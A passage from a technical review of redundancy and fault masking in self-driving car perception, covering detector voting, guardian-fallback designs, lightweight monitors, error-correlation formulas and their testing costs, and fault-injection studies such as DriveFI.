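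They also tried every pair from a set of seven detectors. FCOS and SSD, two detectors of different design, had the highest coverage and failed together on about 7 per cent of objects and ghosts, compared with about 15 per cent for pairs from the YOLO family. But a pair with complementary errors still needs a good way to choose between the two detectors' outputs. Even with every group kept, FCOS and SSD together scored 0.551, less than the 0.570 that FCOS scored alone.

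### Voting when some models are damaged

In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested voting among models that worked properly at first but later developed faults. Their three traffic-sign classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet, were initially right on 96.0, 92.1 and 93.0 per cent of 12,630 test images. The researchers then replaced one weight in the first layer of each network with a random value, to imitate a memory fault or an attack, and accuracy fell to between 75 and 77 per cent.

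The researchers used the average error rates to model a long-running system. Each classifier becomes damaged after 1,523 seconds on average and stops working after another 1,523. The system restarts a stopped classifier in half a second. In some versions, it also restarts one classifier every 300 seconds whether or not it seems faulty, which they call proactive rejuvenation.

| Arrangement | Reliability without scheduled restarts | With scheduled restarts |
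|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two that must agree | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three with a majority vote | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Scheduled restarts helped a single classifier more than adding two others did. The figures for three classifiers also appear to be too high. They imply that three damaged classifiers are right more often (92.7 per cent) than two healthy ones and a damaged one (88.2 per cent). The cause is a formula that multiplies one term by the error rate twice. The general formula earlier in the same paper does not, and simplifies to

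F = p (3α − 2α²)

F is the probability that the majority is wrong, p is the error rate of one classifier, and α is the share of errors that two classifiers have in common. Wen and colleagues measured p as 6.3 per cent and α as 37 per cent. If the errors were independent, α would equal p. The measured values give an F of 5.3 per cent, whereas the published results are based on an F of 1.1 per cent.

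Three healthy classifiers would therefore be right on 94.7 per cent of images. That is one percentage point better than their average but worse than AlexNet alone. The formula is rough because it treats all three as equally accurate. The same correction lowers the long-run figure without scheduled restarts from 90.3 to about 86 per cent, barely above a single classifier's.

Two classifiers scored best because the model does not count a skipped decision as an error. Even when both are healthy, they would disagree on about 8 per cent of images. Wen and colleagues caution that the result does not hold where skipping is unsafe and note that safety-critical systems usually limit the number of skips in a row.

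### Why a car cannot simply skip a decision

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues simulated a car following another vehicle in CARLA (*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, 2024). They used small, medium and large versions of the YOLOv5 detector, and damaged some by changing random weights. Two detectors agreed if their boxes had the same label and overlapped by more than 0.8. Without enough agreement, the voter gave no output and the car kept its speed.

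| Detectors in use | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 of 10 for each of three detectors |
| One damaged | 9 of 10 for each of three detectors |
| Two, both healthy | 0 of 10 |
| Two, one damaged | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Three, one damaged | 0 of 10 in both combinations |
| Three, two damaged | 5 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Three, all damaged | 8 of 10 |

With two detectors, one damaged detector was enough to make the voter withhold its output, and the car tended to run into the vehicle in front. With three, the two healthy detectors outvoted the damaged one. Three detectors did better than two here, the reverse of the traffic-sign result, because withholding an output could cause a crash.

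### What restarting the models added

The 2025 study used the same three detectors on eight CARLA routes lasting about 30 seconds each. A detector became damaged after 8 seconds on average and stopped working after another 16. Every 3 seconds, the system restarted one detector, choosing a damaged one with a probability of two-thirds. Wen and colleagues ran each route five times with these scheduled restarts and five times without.

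The car collided in 33 of 40 runs without scheduled restarts and in none of 40 with them. In tests of longer intervals on one route, the car collided in one of five runs with a restart every 5 seconds, two of five at 7 seconds and three of five at 9 seconds.

This is strong evidence that a vote stops masking faults when they build up faster than the system repairs them. It doesn't show how much the voting itself contributed, because the driving test did not include one detector running alone with scheduled restarts. Forty runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 7 per cent.

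The faults did not have a common cause. The researchers damaged the detectors one after another, at random times and with different random weights, so a majority was often still healthy. They did not test a fault that affected all three at once, such as low sun in the shared camera image or an attack on software that all three use.

Restarting would not help with ordinary learned errors either, because it reloads the original weights. A detector that never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs would still fail to recognise them. The three detectors also belong to one family, and Nagao and Machida found that members of that family share many of their errors.

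### A checker and a backup

Majority voting works only when the models' answers can match. Three models that estimate the position of a lane may give three slightly different curves, with no majority for any of them. For such cases, Mobileye proposes an arrangement called primary-guardian-fallback. The primary estimates where the lane is, the guardian checks whether that estimate is valid, and the fallback makes its own estimate. The system uses the primary's estimate if the guardian accepts it, and otherwise uses the fallback's.

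The output is wrong in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

Each case of system failure requires at least two parts to fail. If each part fails independently with probability ε, the system fails with probability of about 3ε², the same as for a majority vote among three models. If ε is 1 per cent, the system fails about 0.03 per cent of the time.

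The guardian matters most in this calculation. Suppose worn lane markings cause errors in both the primary and the guardian, so that the guardian accepts a fifth of the primary's wrong estimates. The first case alone then has a probability of 0.2 per cent, about seven times the total for independent failures. A better fallback would not reduce this probability, because the system does not use the fallback when the guardian accepts the primary's estimate.

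### What a simpler monitor cannot detect

Three full perception channels need a lot of computing power. Researchers at Intel designed an alternative that needs less, in which a simple monitor combines two checks on one complex channel (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021, *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*).

The first check divides the area around the car into square cells and marks those where the lidar detects an obstacle. The monitor raises an alarm if the main channel reports no object at a marked cell, or reports one where no cells are marked. The second check compares each object's position and speed between frames and rejects physically unrealistic motion, such as an acceleration of more than 7 m/s². On a low-power processor of a kind that could meet automotive safety standards, the first check took about 18 milliseconds and the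 second about 13.

Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor by inserting errors into correct object lists from CARLA. They aimed to detect position errors of about 1 metre and speed errors of about 3 m/s, which they considered large enough to be dangerous in many situations.

| Error in the main channel | Does the monitor detect it? |
|---|---|
| Object placed too far away | Yes, usually, if the error is more than 0.7 metres |
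| Object placed too close | Not reliably |
| Wrong speed on occasional frames | Yes, if the error is more than 2 m/s |
| Same speed error on every frame | Reliably only if the error is more than 6 m/s |
| Error in an object hidden from the lidar | Not with the lidar check |
| Wrong class | Neither check examines it |

The constant speed error is the most worrying. If the main channel reports a stopped car as moving away at 5 m/s on every frame, the monitor may accept it because the reported speed never changes. A tracker doesn't remove a constant error either, so the two safeguards share a weakness.

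Buerkle and colleagues argue that underestimating the distance to an object is usually safe because the car becomes more cautious. For the same reason, they treat ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there) as a comfort problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, however, count needless braking as a danger.

The tests on recorded nuScenes lidar data covered only position errors, and the monitor detected about 90 per cent of the larger ones. It missed others because the lidar could not detect partly or fully hidden objects. If the main channel uses the same lidar, a dark car that reflects too little laser light can be missing from both the object list and the monitor's cells.

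False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. The motion check had a false-alarm rate below 0.5 per cent. If that rate applies to each object in each frame, 30 objects at ten frames a second could produce up to 1.5 false alarms a second, too many for the car to brake for each one.

The study covers only detection. Buerkle and colleagues suggest that the planner could respond to an alarm by assuming the worst case, for example about an object's speed. The car would then probably slow down, which is degradation rather than masking.

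### What developers claim for their current systems

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system with separate models for sensing, planning and acting. It combines hand-written rules for safe driving with cameras, radar, lidar and map data from other cars. The company calls the sensing paths independent and claims they keep the car safe in unusual situations, but gives no measured failure rates for any path or for the whole system.

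Mobileye has made stronger claims about an earlier design. I-Connect007's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite* describes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, each supposedly able to support self-driving alone. Separate sensors are good evidence that a dirty camera lens will not affect both subsystems. But if both feed the same planner, a planning error still affects the whole car.

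Mobileye is also adding a layer that interprets the wider context of a scene. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that it runs separately from, and more slowly than, the layer that makes safety-critical decisions. A slow layer might correct a mistake in choosing a lane, but not one that requires braking within half a second.

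General Motors favours a similar mixture. Its *Compound AI* (2026) presents this as a middle path between a chain of separate modules and a single learned network, and claims that it combines the advantages of learning from large amounts of data with safety and interpretability.

Mobileye also uses data from a tracker of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software to argue that more training data alone does not fix rare errors. This criticism of a competitor does not show that Mobileye's own arrangement masks those errors better.

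These accounts describe which channels a car has and what each is supposed to do. To claim credit for masking, an analyst would also need to know how often the channels fail together and what the car does when they disagree. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Buerkle and colleagues are better evidence about the mechanisms, but they tested research systems, mostly in simulation, rather than these products.

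### When one network does everything

Some developers train a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs the path the car should follow. This end-to-end design may have no separate detector, tracker or fusion rule, so the analyst has far fewer places to examine masking.

The network may still bridge gaps in detection. If it receives several recent frames, or keeps a memory of them, it can learn that a recently visible car is probably still there. But it has no setting that makes it keep a car for a fixed number of missed frames, such as nine. The analyst has to measure the limit by hiding a car from the input for longer and longer periods until the planned path changes. The limit may differ between a lorry and a cyclist, or between day and night.

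Several end-to-end networks are also hard to combine by voting. If an obstacle blocks the road, one network may steer left around it and another right. Both paths are safe, but their average leads straight into the obstacle. A guardian that accepts or rejects a complete path avoids this problem.

The guardian then needs its own way to perceive the road. If it relies on an object list that the driving network produces as a by-product, a pedestrian missing from the network's internal representation may be missing from the list too. A separate detector or a lidar monitor gives a more independent check, but it can reject a dangerous path only if it detects the obstacle.

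The car's inertia limits the effect of very short errors in any design. If the network wrongly releases the brakes for one frame during braking at 3 m/s², the car ends up only 0.3 m/s too fast, and the next frame can correct the command. This is recovery rather than masking, because the error reaches the brakes. Over ten frames, the same error would leave the car 3 m/s too fast, with less road left to stop in.

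## Estimating how often redundant channels fail together

A second perception channel protects a car only when it is right where the first is wrong. If the two channels' errors are independent, the probability that both fail on the same frame is the product of their error rates, which can be very small. But channels that observe the same road tend to fail in the same difficult scenes, and even a weak correlation between their errors makes the joint failure rate far higher than that product.

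### The two-channel formula

Suppose each channel is wrong on a share p of all frames. Give each channel an indicator that is 1 on the frames where it is wrong and 0 on the others. The error correlation ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two indicators:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p (1 − p))

The top line is the excess of joint failures over the rate expected under independence, p². The bottom line is the variance of each indicator, which scales the result so that ρ is 0 for independent errors and 1 for channels that always fail together. Solving for the joint failure rate gives

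P(both fail) = ρ p (1 − p) + p² ≈ ρp + p²

The approximation is good when p is small. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses this formula to calculate how much testing a redundant design could save. The table applies the formula to two channels that each fail once in 10,000 frames.

| Error correlation | Joint failure rate | Improvement over one channel |
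|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 99 times |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | none |

A correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible in most statistical work, makes joint failures here about 100 times as common as independence predicts, because ρp is much larger than p². The two terms are equal when ρ equals p, so more reliable channels need an even lower correlation to keep joint failures close to the rate independence predicts. If both channels fail a tenth as often, joint failures become 100 times rarer under independence, but only about ten times rarer if ρ stays at 0.01.

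For rare errors, ρ is also roughly the probability that one channel fails given that the other has failed, as *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) points out. An engineer who claims a correlation of 0.01 between camera and radar errors is therefore claiming that the radar finds about 99 of every 100 obstacles that the camera misses.

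When the channels have different error rates, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = ρ √( p₁ (1 − p₁) p₂ (1 − p₂) ) + p₁p₂

The two sensors in the fusion example miss 5 and 10 per cent of obstacles. Both miss the same obstacle 0.5 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but 1.8 per cent of the time if the correlation is 0.2. If the weaker sensor misses everything that the stronger one misses, it detects nothing extra, yet the correlation is only 0.69. An analyst should therefore ask for the joint failure rate as well as the correlation.

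### Why separately built channels fail on the same scenes

Two channels that share no parts can still fail together. Suppose 1 per cent of scenes are hard, for example because a pedestrian in dark clothes is crossing an unlit road. Each channel misses the obstacle in half of the hard scenes and in 0.1 per cent of the others. Within each kind of scene, the two channels' errors are independent.

average miss rate = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.6%

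joint miss rate = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.25%

Multiplying the average rates would give 0.0036 per cent, so the true joint rate is about 70 times higher. Almost all the joint misses come from the hard scenes. An analyst who pooled all the scenes would measure a correlation of 0.41 because darkness is a common cause of both channels' failures, although neither channel influences the other.

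Eckhardt and Lee proved the general result for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They define the difficulty θ of an input as the probability that a program fails on it, when the program comes from a randomly chosen team. Two separate teams' programs both fail on that input with probability θ², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

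Because the variance of the difficulty cannot be negative, separately written programs fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. On average, the programs failed on only about 0.07 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

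Littlewood and Miller offered a way out in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). If two channels use different methods, A and B, an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be zero or negative. If it is negative, two well-chosen methods could fail together less often than independent ones would. In the next table, 1 per cent of scenes are still hard for each channel, and the miss rates are the same as before. Only the overlap between the two sets of hard scenes changes.

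| Share of one channel's hard scenes that are also hard for the other | Joint miss rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25% | 70 times |
| Half | 0.13% | 35 times |
| A tenth | 0.026% | 7 times |
| None | 0.0011% | 0.3 times |

This is the theoretical reason to add a radar instead of a second camera. It also sets a demanding standard, because an overlap of only a tenth still makes joint misses seven times as common as they would be if the channels failed independently.

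### Correlations between small image classifiers

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how much neural networks overlap. They trained pairs of small networks to classify images of handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset or animals and vehicles from CIFAR10. The two networks in a pair could differ in training images, architecture (two or three convolutional layers) and the method used to set their starting weights. The researchers tried all eight combinations and repeated each ten times.

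The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Training on separate images lowered the correlation from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for animals and vehicles.

The lower correlation came with lower accuracy, though. Putting Gottschalk and colleagues' figures into the two-channel formula shows what this does to joint failures:

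| Images | The two networks | Correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Alike in all three respects | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Different in all three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% |
| Animals and vehicles | Alike in all three respects | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Animals and vehicles | Different in all three | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

The more diverse pair failed together as often as the other pair on letters, and more often on animals and vehicles despite the lower correlation. The drop in accuracy is puzzling, because the researchers write that every network trained on half of the available images to keep the comparison fair.

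Architecture may matter more when the designs differ by more than one layer. Wen and colleagues tested three traffic-sign classifiers with quite different designs and found that they share 37 per cent of their errors, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. This correlation is half the one Gottschalk and colleagues found for letters, but it still limits the gain from a second classifier to a factor of less than three.

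If the errors are correlated because some images are hard for both networks, the correlation should disappear among images of similar difficulty. An analyst could then group images by difficulty and treat errors as independent within each group. Gottschalk and colleagues tried this by sorting the test images into eight equal groups according to how uncertain the two networks were. Even in the most uncertain group, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45, and in the most confident groups it was close to 1.

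So when both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Some of these images may be mislabeled. But if the errors are real, they are the worst kind for a redundant system, because the networks agree and both report high confidence.

### Training networks to make different mistakes

The researchers also tried to train the networks to make different errors. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer during training, an extra penalty pushed the other away from that answer. A weight controlled how much this penalty counted relative to ordinary accuracy.

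With two networks and a moderate weight, the correlation on letters fell to about 0.5, and the share of letters that at least one network classified correctly rose by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 per cent. Larger weights did harm. At the highest weight, the correlation was below 0.3, but average accuracy had fallen from more than 91 per cent to about 72 per cent.

Five networks gave a similar result. The last row of this table is a calculation for comparison, which assumes five networks with independent errors.

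| Training on letters | Mean correlation | Accuracy of each network | At least one right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each network separately | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Together, moderate penalty | 0.53 | 85–91% | 97% | 90% |
| Together, strong penalty | 0.43 | 39–91% | 93% | 64% |
| Independent errors | 0 | 91% | more than 99.99% | 99.4% |

Without the penalty, all five networks were wrong at once on about 4 per cent of the letters. If they had failed independently, that would have happened on about six letters in a million. A majority vote was right on 92 per cent of letters, hardly better than one network alone. Gottschalk and colleagues give 96 per cent as the theoretical accuracy of a majority vote, but that figure would fit much less accurate networks.

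A different penalty, aimed directly at the correlation, made it negative, but the networks improved less than with the original penalty. A network can become less correlated with another by making new mistakes, so a low correlation helps little unless the error rates also stay low.

### Five views of the same digit

To roughly imitate several sensors, the researchers rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles, flattened each view into an image and gave each of five networks one of the views. The mean correlation was 0.24, much lower than for letters.

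The networks were each right on 70 to 82 per cent of digits. All five were wrong together on 3 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent if their errors had been independent. The five letter networks all failed together slightly more often, even though they were far more accurate individually. A majority was right on 82 per cent of digits, compared with about 90 per cent under independence. The penalty for shared mistakes brought no further benefit.

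This suggests that different inputs reduce joint failures more than different training does. How much more is unclear, because recognizing digits is a different task from recognizing letters, and the published results do not include five networks that all had the same view. Five views of a digit are also a poor model of a camera, a lidar and a radar, which respond to different physical properties, so failures of the real sensors could be much less correlated.

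The whole study has other limits. The letters are 28 pixels wide, and the networks classify single images instead of finding objects in a street. Their error rates, from 9 to 34 per cent, are hundreds of times too high for a safety argument. Gottschalk and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they do not carry over directly to physically different sensors. The figure of 0.6 is good evidence that independence needs proof, but it is not suitable for use in a hazard analysis.

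### Shared errors among large language models

Recent studies show that shared errors occur in large language models as well as in tiny networks. These models are far more capable and come from competing companies, but the studies used multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about camera-based perception.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer did so 99.87 per cent of the time, although there is no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors. One likely reason is that an accurate model already answers the easy questions correctly, so the questions it gets wrong are hard for every model or wrongly marked.

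If the same is true of object detectors, improving two channels could raise the correlation between their failures. A correlation measured on early versions, which fail often enough to give plenty of data, would then be too low for the finished system.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Nagao and Machida found a similar gap between what at least one object detector gets right and what a vote can get right.

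Confidence does not reliably expose shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of them, and GPT-4.1 and Claude both had high confidence in the wrong answers they shared. The evidence that they chose the same wrong option more often than chance is weak, since one comparison rested on only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant.

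None of these percentages is an error correlation, so an analyst cannot put them into the two-channel formula. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. They are both wrong on four questions and give the same wrong answer on three of those. Their agreement when both are wrong is 75 per cent, but their error correlation is 0.33. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. In this example, that is three out of 16, or 19 per cent.

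The choice of measure depends on how the machine uses the channels' outputs. If two channels misread a speed limit of 30, one as 50 and the other as 80, the car can detect the conflict and slow down. If both read 50, comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The same is true whenever both channels miss a pedestrian, because both report an empty road.

### What correlation does to separate testing

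The case for testing redundant sensors one at a time rests on a limit on such joint failures. In Mobileye's 2017 proposal for a majority vote among three subsystems, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express this limit with a constant c:

P(both fail) ≤ c p₁p₂

If c is 1, joint failures are at most as common as under independence. The condition sets only an upper limit because failing together less often does no harm. With c included, the earlier bound of 6p² for the majority decision becomes 6cp².

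The proposal gives physical reasons for expecting c to be small, but no measured value. For two channels with equal error rates, c and the correlation are related by

c ≈ 1 + ρ / p

The earlier figure of one error in about 77,000 hours for each subsystem assumes that c is 1. If each hour of driving counts as one trial, a correlation of 0.01 makes c about 770 at that error rate. To meet the target with that correlation, each subsystem could make only one error in about 60 million hours. Separate testing would still take fewer hours than the billion needed to test the whole system, but by a factor of about 17 instead of 13,000.

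Berk and colleagues calculated the same effect for three identical sensors with a majority vote. Their target is less than one safety-relevant error in ten million hours, with 95 per cent probability, and they assume an error-free test drive.

| Error correlation | Test driving for each sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 or less | up to 5,900 hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours |

The 40-hour figure comes from a synthetic example and depends on errors coinciding within one measurement cycle of 0.05 seconds. If each error lasted two seconds, two sensors' errors would overlap about 80 times as often, even if the errors began independently.

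They also calculated that, for three sensors that each meet the target on their own, a correlation of 0.00001 makes the majority fail 7.1 million times as often as it would under independence. The majority would still fail over 30,000 times less often than a single sensor. A small correlation can therefore make a calculation based on independence far too optimistic, even when the redundant design is still much better than one sensor.

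### The data needed to show that a correlation is low

Gottschalk and colleagues argue that measuring the correlation to show that it is low enough to justify separate testing takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

For two channels, the full benefit of redundancy requires ρ to be no larger than about p. When the true correlation is zero, the standard error of a measured correlation is about 1/√N, where N is the number of labelled frames. The engineer therefore needs

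z / √N ≤ p, or N ≥ z² / p²

The factor z² depends on the confidence level and ranges from about 2.7 to 13.8 in their calculation. To show directly, at 95 per cent confidence, that the pair fails together on no more than p² of frames, the engineer needs about 3/p² frames without a joint failure. If p is 1 in 10,000, the first method requires at least 270 million frames and the second requires 300 million.

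The normal approximation behind the first figure is poor for such rare errors, but simple counting leads to the same conclusion. Two independent channels would fail together once in 100 million frames, and distinguishing that rate from twice that rate would require examining hundreds of millions of frames.

A weaker claim needs fewer frames. Three million frames without a joint failure would support a claim that the correlation is at most about 0.01, and so a hundredfold improvement over one channel. But those frames already demonstrate the joint failure rate directly, so calculating the correlation doesn't reduce the number of frames needed.

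Gottschalk and colleagues also estimate how many labelled frames it would take to test a whole car. They start from one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres of driving in Germany. In their most favourable case, the test uses one frame every ten metres, the car must be ten times as safe as a human driver, and perception may cause half of the remaining risk. A factor of three for statistical confidence brings the total to 1.5 trillion labelled frames. The last column of the table uses their lowest labelling cost, 0.775 euros a frame.

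| Test | Frames | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two independent channels, tested separately | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

Several of these factors are guesses, as the researchers acknowledge, so the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but the differences between the rows are much larger. A feasible test becomes infeasible at a correlation of 0.01, which is far below what they measured between networks trained without a penalty for shared mistakes.

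Their argument applies only when the proof rests on data alone. An engineer can also argue from physics that darkness does not affect a radar, and support this with targeted tests. This is evidence against one common cause, but it does not exclude a cause that nobody has thought of, and it gives no value for ρ.

### Measuring correlation on real sensors

To measure how strongly the failures of a car's camera, lidar and radar are correlated, an analyst needs to know what was really on the road. People usually supply this information by labeling the recorded images and lidar points. If a pedestrian is invisible in both, the labelers will probably miss her too, and the analyst will count a joint failure as two correct answers.

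Comparing the channels with each other leaves the same gap. In the earlier example with 1 per cent of hard scenes, a million scenes with an obstacle would produce about 7,000 disagreements and 2,500 joint misses. An analyst who counted only the disagreements and assumed the channels fail independently would infer that each channel misses 0.35 per cent of obstacles and that both miss the obstacle in about 12 of the million scenes, when the true number is about 200 times higher.

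Mario Berk and his colleagues have worked on statistical methods that estimate sensor error rates from redundant sensors without a separate reference. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied this approach to Waymo's public driving data. They converted object lists into maps of where objects were present or absent, and used the maps to estimate each sensor's reliability. Some estimates came close to the correct values, but they were not robust to changes in the method's parameters.

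These error rates are for individual sensors and don't measure the correlation between them. Berk (2018) lists the statistical dependence of perception errors as a subject for future work. A value of ρ in a hazard analysis is an assumption until someone measures this dependence for the given set of sensors.

On a test track, engineers can supply the missing reference by fitting a dummy pedestrian with its own satellite positioning receiver. They then know where the dummy is even when fog or darkness hides it from every sensor on the car, so they can count joint misses directly. But they choose the fog, the clothing and the distance themselves, so the count gives the joint failure rate for those scenes, not how often they occur on the road.

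## Testing masking by injecting errors into the whole system

A joint failure rate measures how often two channels are wrong together, but not whether the car then brakes too late. To find that out, engineers use fault injection, which means inserting errors into a running system and observing what the car does. They mostly do this in simulation, because deleting a pedestrian from a real car's perception in traffic would be too dangerous.

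### One injected error, step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a car approaching a stopped car masks a gap of half a second in detection.

1. Choose the error's type, duration, place in the software and scene. Here the detector loses the stopped car for five frames, starting 30 metres away, at 40 km/h on a dry road.
2. Run the scene several times without the error. These golden runs show how much the car's behaviour varies anyway.
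3. Run the scene again and delete the stopped car from the detector's output for those five frames.
4. Let the simulation respond in a closed loop, so that if the car releases its brakes, the next sensor data show the stopped car closer.
5. Save the output of every stage and look for the point where the error disappears. If the track continues through the gap, the tracker masked it. If the track vanishes but the braking command stays the same, the planner did.
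6. Compare the commands and the car's motion with the golden runs.

The analyst can measure how much one stage contributes by repeating the test with that stage's masking switched off, for example by setting coasting to zero frames.

The place of injection determines which stages the test covers.

| Where the error goes in | What can still mask it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Detector, tracker, fusion and planner |
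| Detector output | Tracker, fusion and planner |
| Final object list | Planner only |
| Throttle or brake command | Nothing in software, though later commands can compensate |

To test whether the system masks a learned detector's errors, it is usually best to inject errors at the detector's output. An error injected into the sensor data may never cause a wrong detection, in which case a good result shows only that the detector is robust.

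Timing errors are easier to reproduce with real computing hardware connected to a simulated road. *FaultGene* (2026) describes such a set-up, which delays sensor timestamps, shifts sensor calibration and flips bits in processor registers. When a delay exceeds what the perception model tolerates, the test treats the frame as dropped.

### A masking rate for one error in one situation

For an error pattern e in a situation s, the masking rate is

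m(e, s) = runs with normal behaviour / runs in which the error took effect

"Normal" means within the range of the golden runs. The analyst leaves out runs in which the error never took effect, for instance because the car to be deleted was not in view. A run outside that range may still end safely, so the analyst should count hazards separately.

In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) injected errors into an early version of Openpilot in five simulated scenes with a vehicle ahead. They used a hazard analysis to decide when to inject the errors, for example when the car was already too close to the vehicle ahead and still gaining on it. Of 5,640 planned errors, 3,678 took effect. All but 22 of these changed the throttle, brake or steering, and 1,316 led to a hazard, such as leaving the lane.

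The system therefore masked 0.6 per cent of the errors, but avoided a hazard in 64 per cent of cases. The first figure is low because the researchers counted an error as masked only if the output matched the error-free output exactly.

Neither figure describes any particular error well:

| Injected error | Took effect | Led to a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lane position from the camera software | 540 | 99.8% |
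| Rain in the camera image | 140 | 92.9% |
| Fog in the camera image | 139 | 0% |
| Random errors in the radar output | 432 | 35.6% |
| Wrong distance from the camera only | 557 | 0% |
| Wrong distance from camera and radar | 557 | 27.3% |

An overall rate depends on the mix of errors in the test. If Rubaiyat and colleagues had added 1,000 more foggy images with the same result, the overall hazard rate would have fallen from 36 to 28 per cent, with no change to the car.

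The camera's wrong distances were harmless because this version took distance mainly from the radar, so the result doesn't show that redundancy worked. The later version that Zhong and colleagues tested gave the camera a veto. A masking rate measured on one version can therefore be useless for another.

### Random and guided errors in DriveFI

The first tools for testing whole driving systems in this way mainly measured the final outcome. In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected errors into a simulated car controlled by a single learned network. They counted traffic violations per kilometre and timed how long each error took to cause one. In their preliminary results, delaying the network's commands by up to two seconds significantly increased violations.

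Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) used a second tool, Kayotee, to trace errors in a driving system from Nvidia through hardware, software, vehicle dynamics and traffic. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Kayotee can characterise error propagation and masking in closed-loop simulation, which AVFI could not. Tracing errors through all four levels matters because an error can disappear at any of them. For example, a tracker may correct a wrong position, or a brief burst of throttle may do no harm because the road is empty.

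The third tool, DriveFI, showed the weakness of random testing. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used it on Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. They ran each scene 50 times without injecting errors. They counted a hazard when the car came within a metre of the obstacle ahead or left its lane.

The first experiment flipped random bits in the graphics processor during 2,400 DriveAV runs. About 1.9 per cent of the flips changed the car's commands and 7.35 per cent made the software crash or freeze, but none led to a hazard. The other 91 per cent had no effect on the commands. This figure is a masking rate for bit flips rather than for detection errors, because many of the flips probably never produced a wrong detection.

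A few flips made the software misclassify objects, in one case for eight frames in a row (about a second), but none of these misclassifications changed the commands. The researchers say the misclassifications occurred 0.02 per cent of the time. That would be less than one run out of 2,400, so it is unclear what they counted.

They then corrupted the outputs of individual modules, for example by removing an obstacle or setting the throttle to its maximum. Random errors lasting a single frame caused no hazards. Some lasting 10 to 100 frames did, and 20 frames of wrong throttle values were enough to make Apollo unsafe. About 5,000 random experiments over several weeks found no hazard from a single error.

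The guided search looks for moments when the car is safe but has little room to spare. It calculates a margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop

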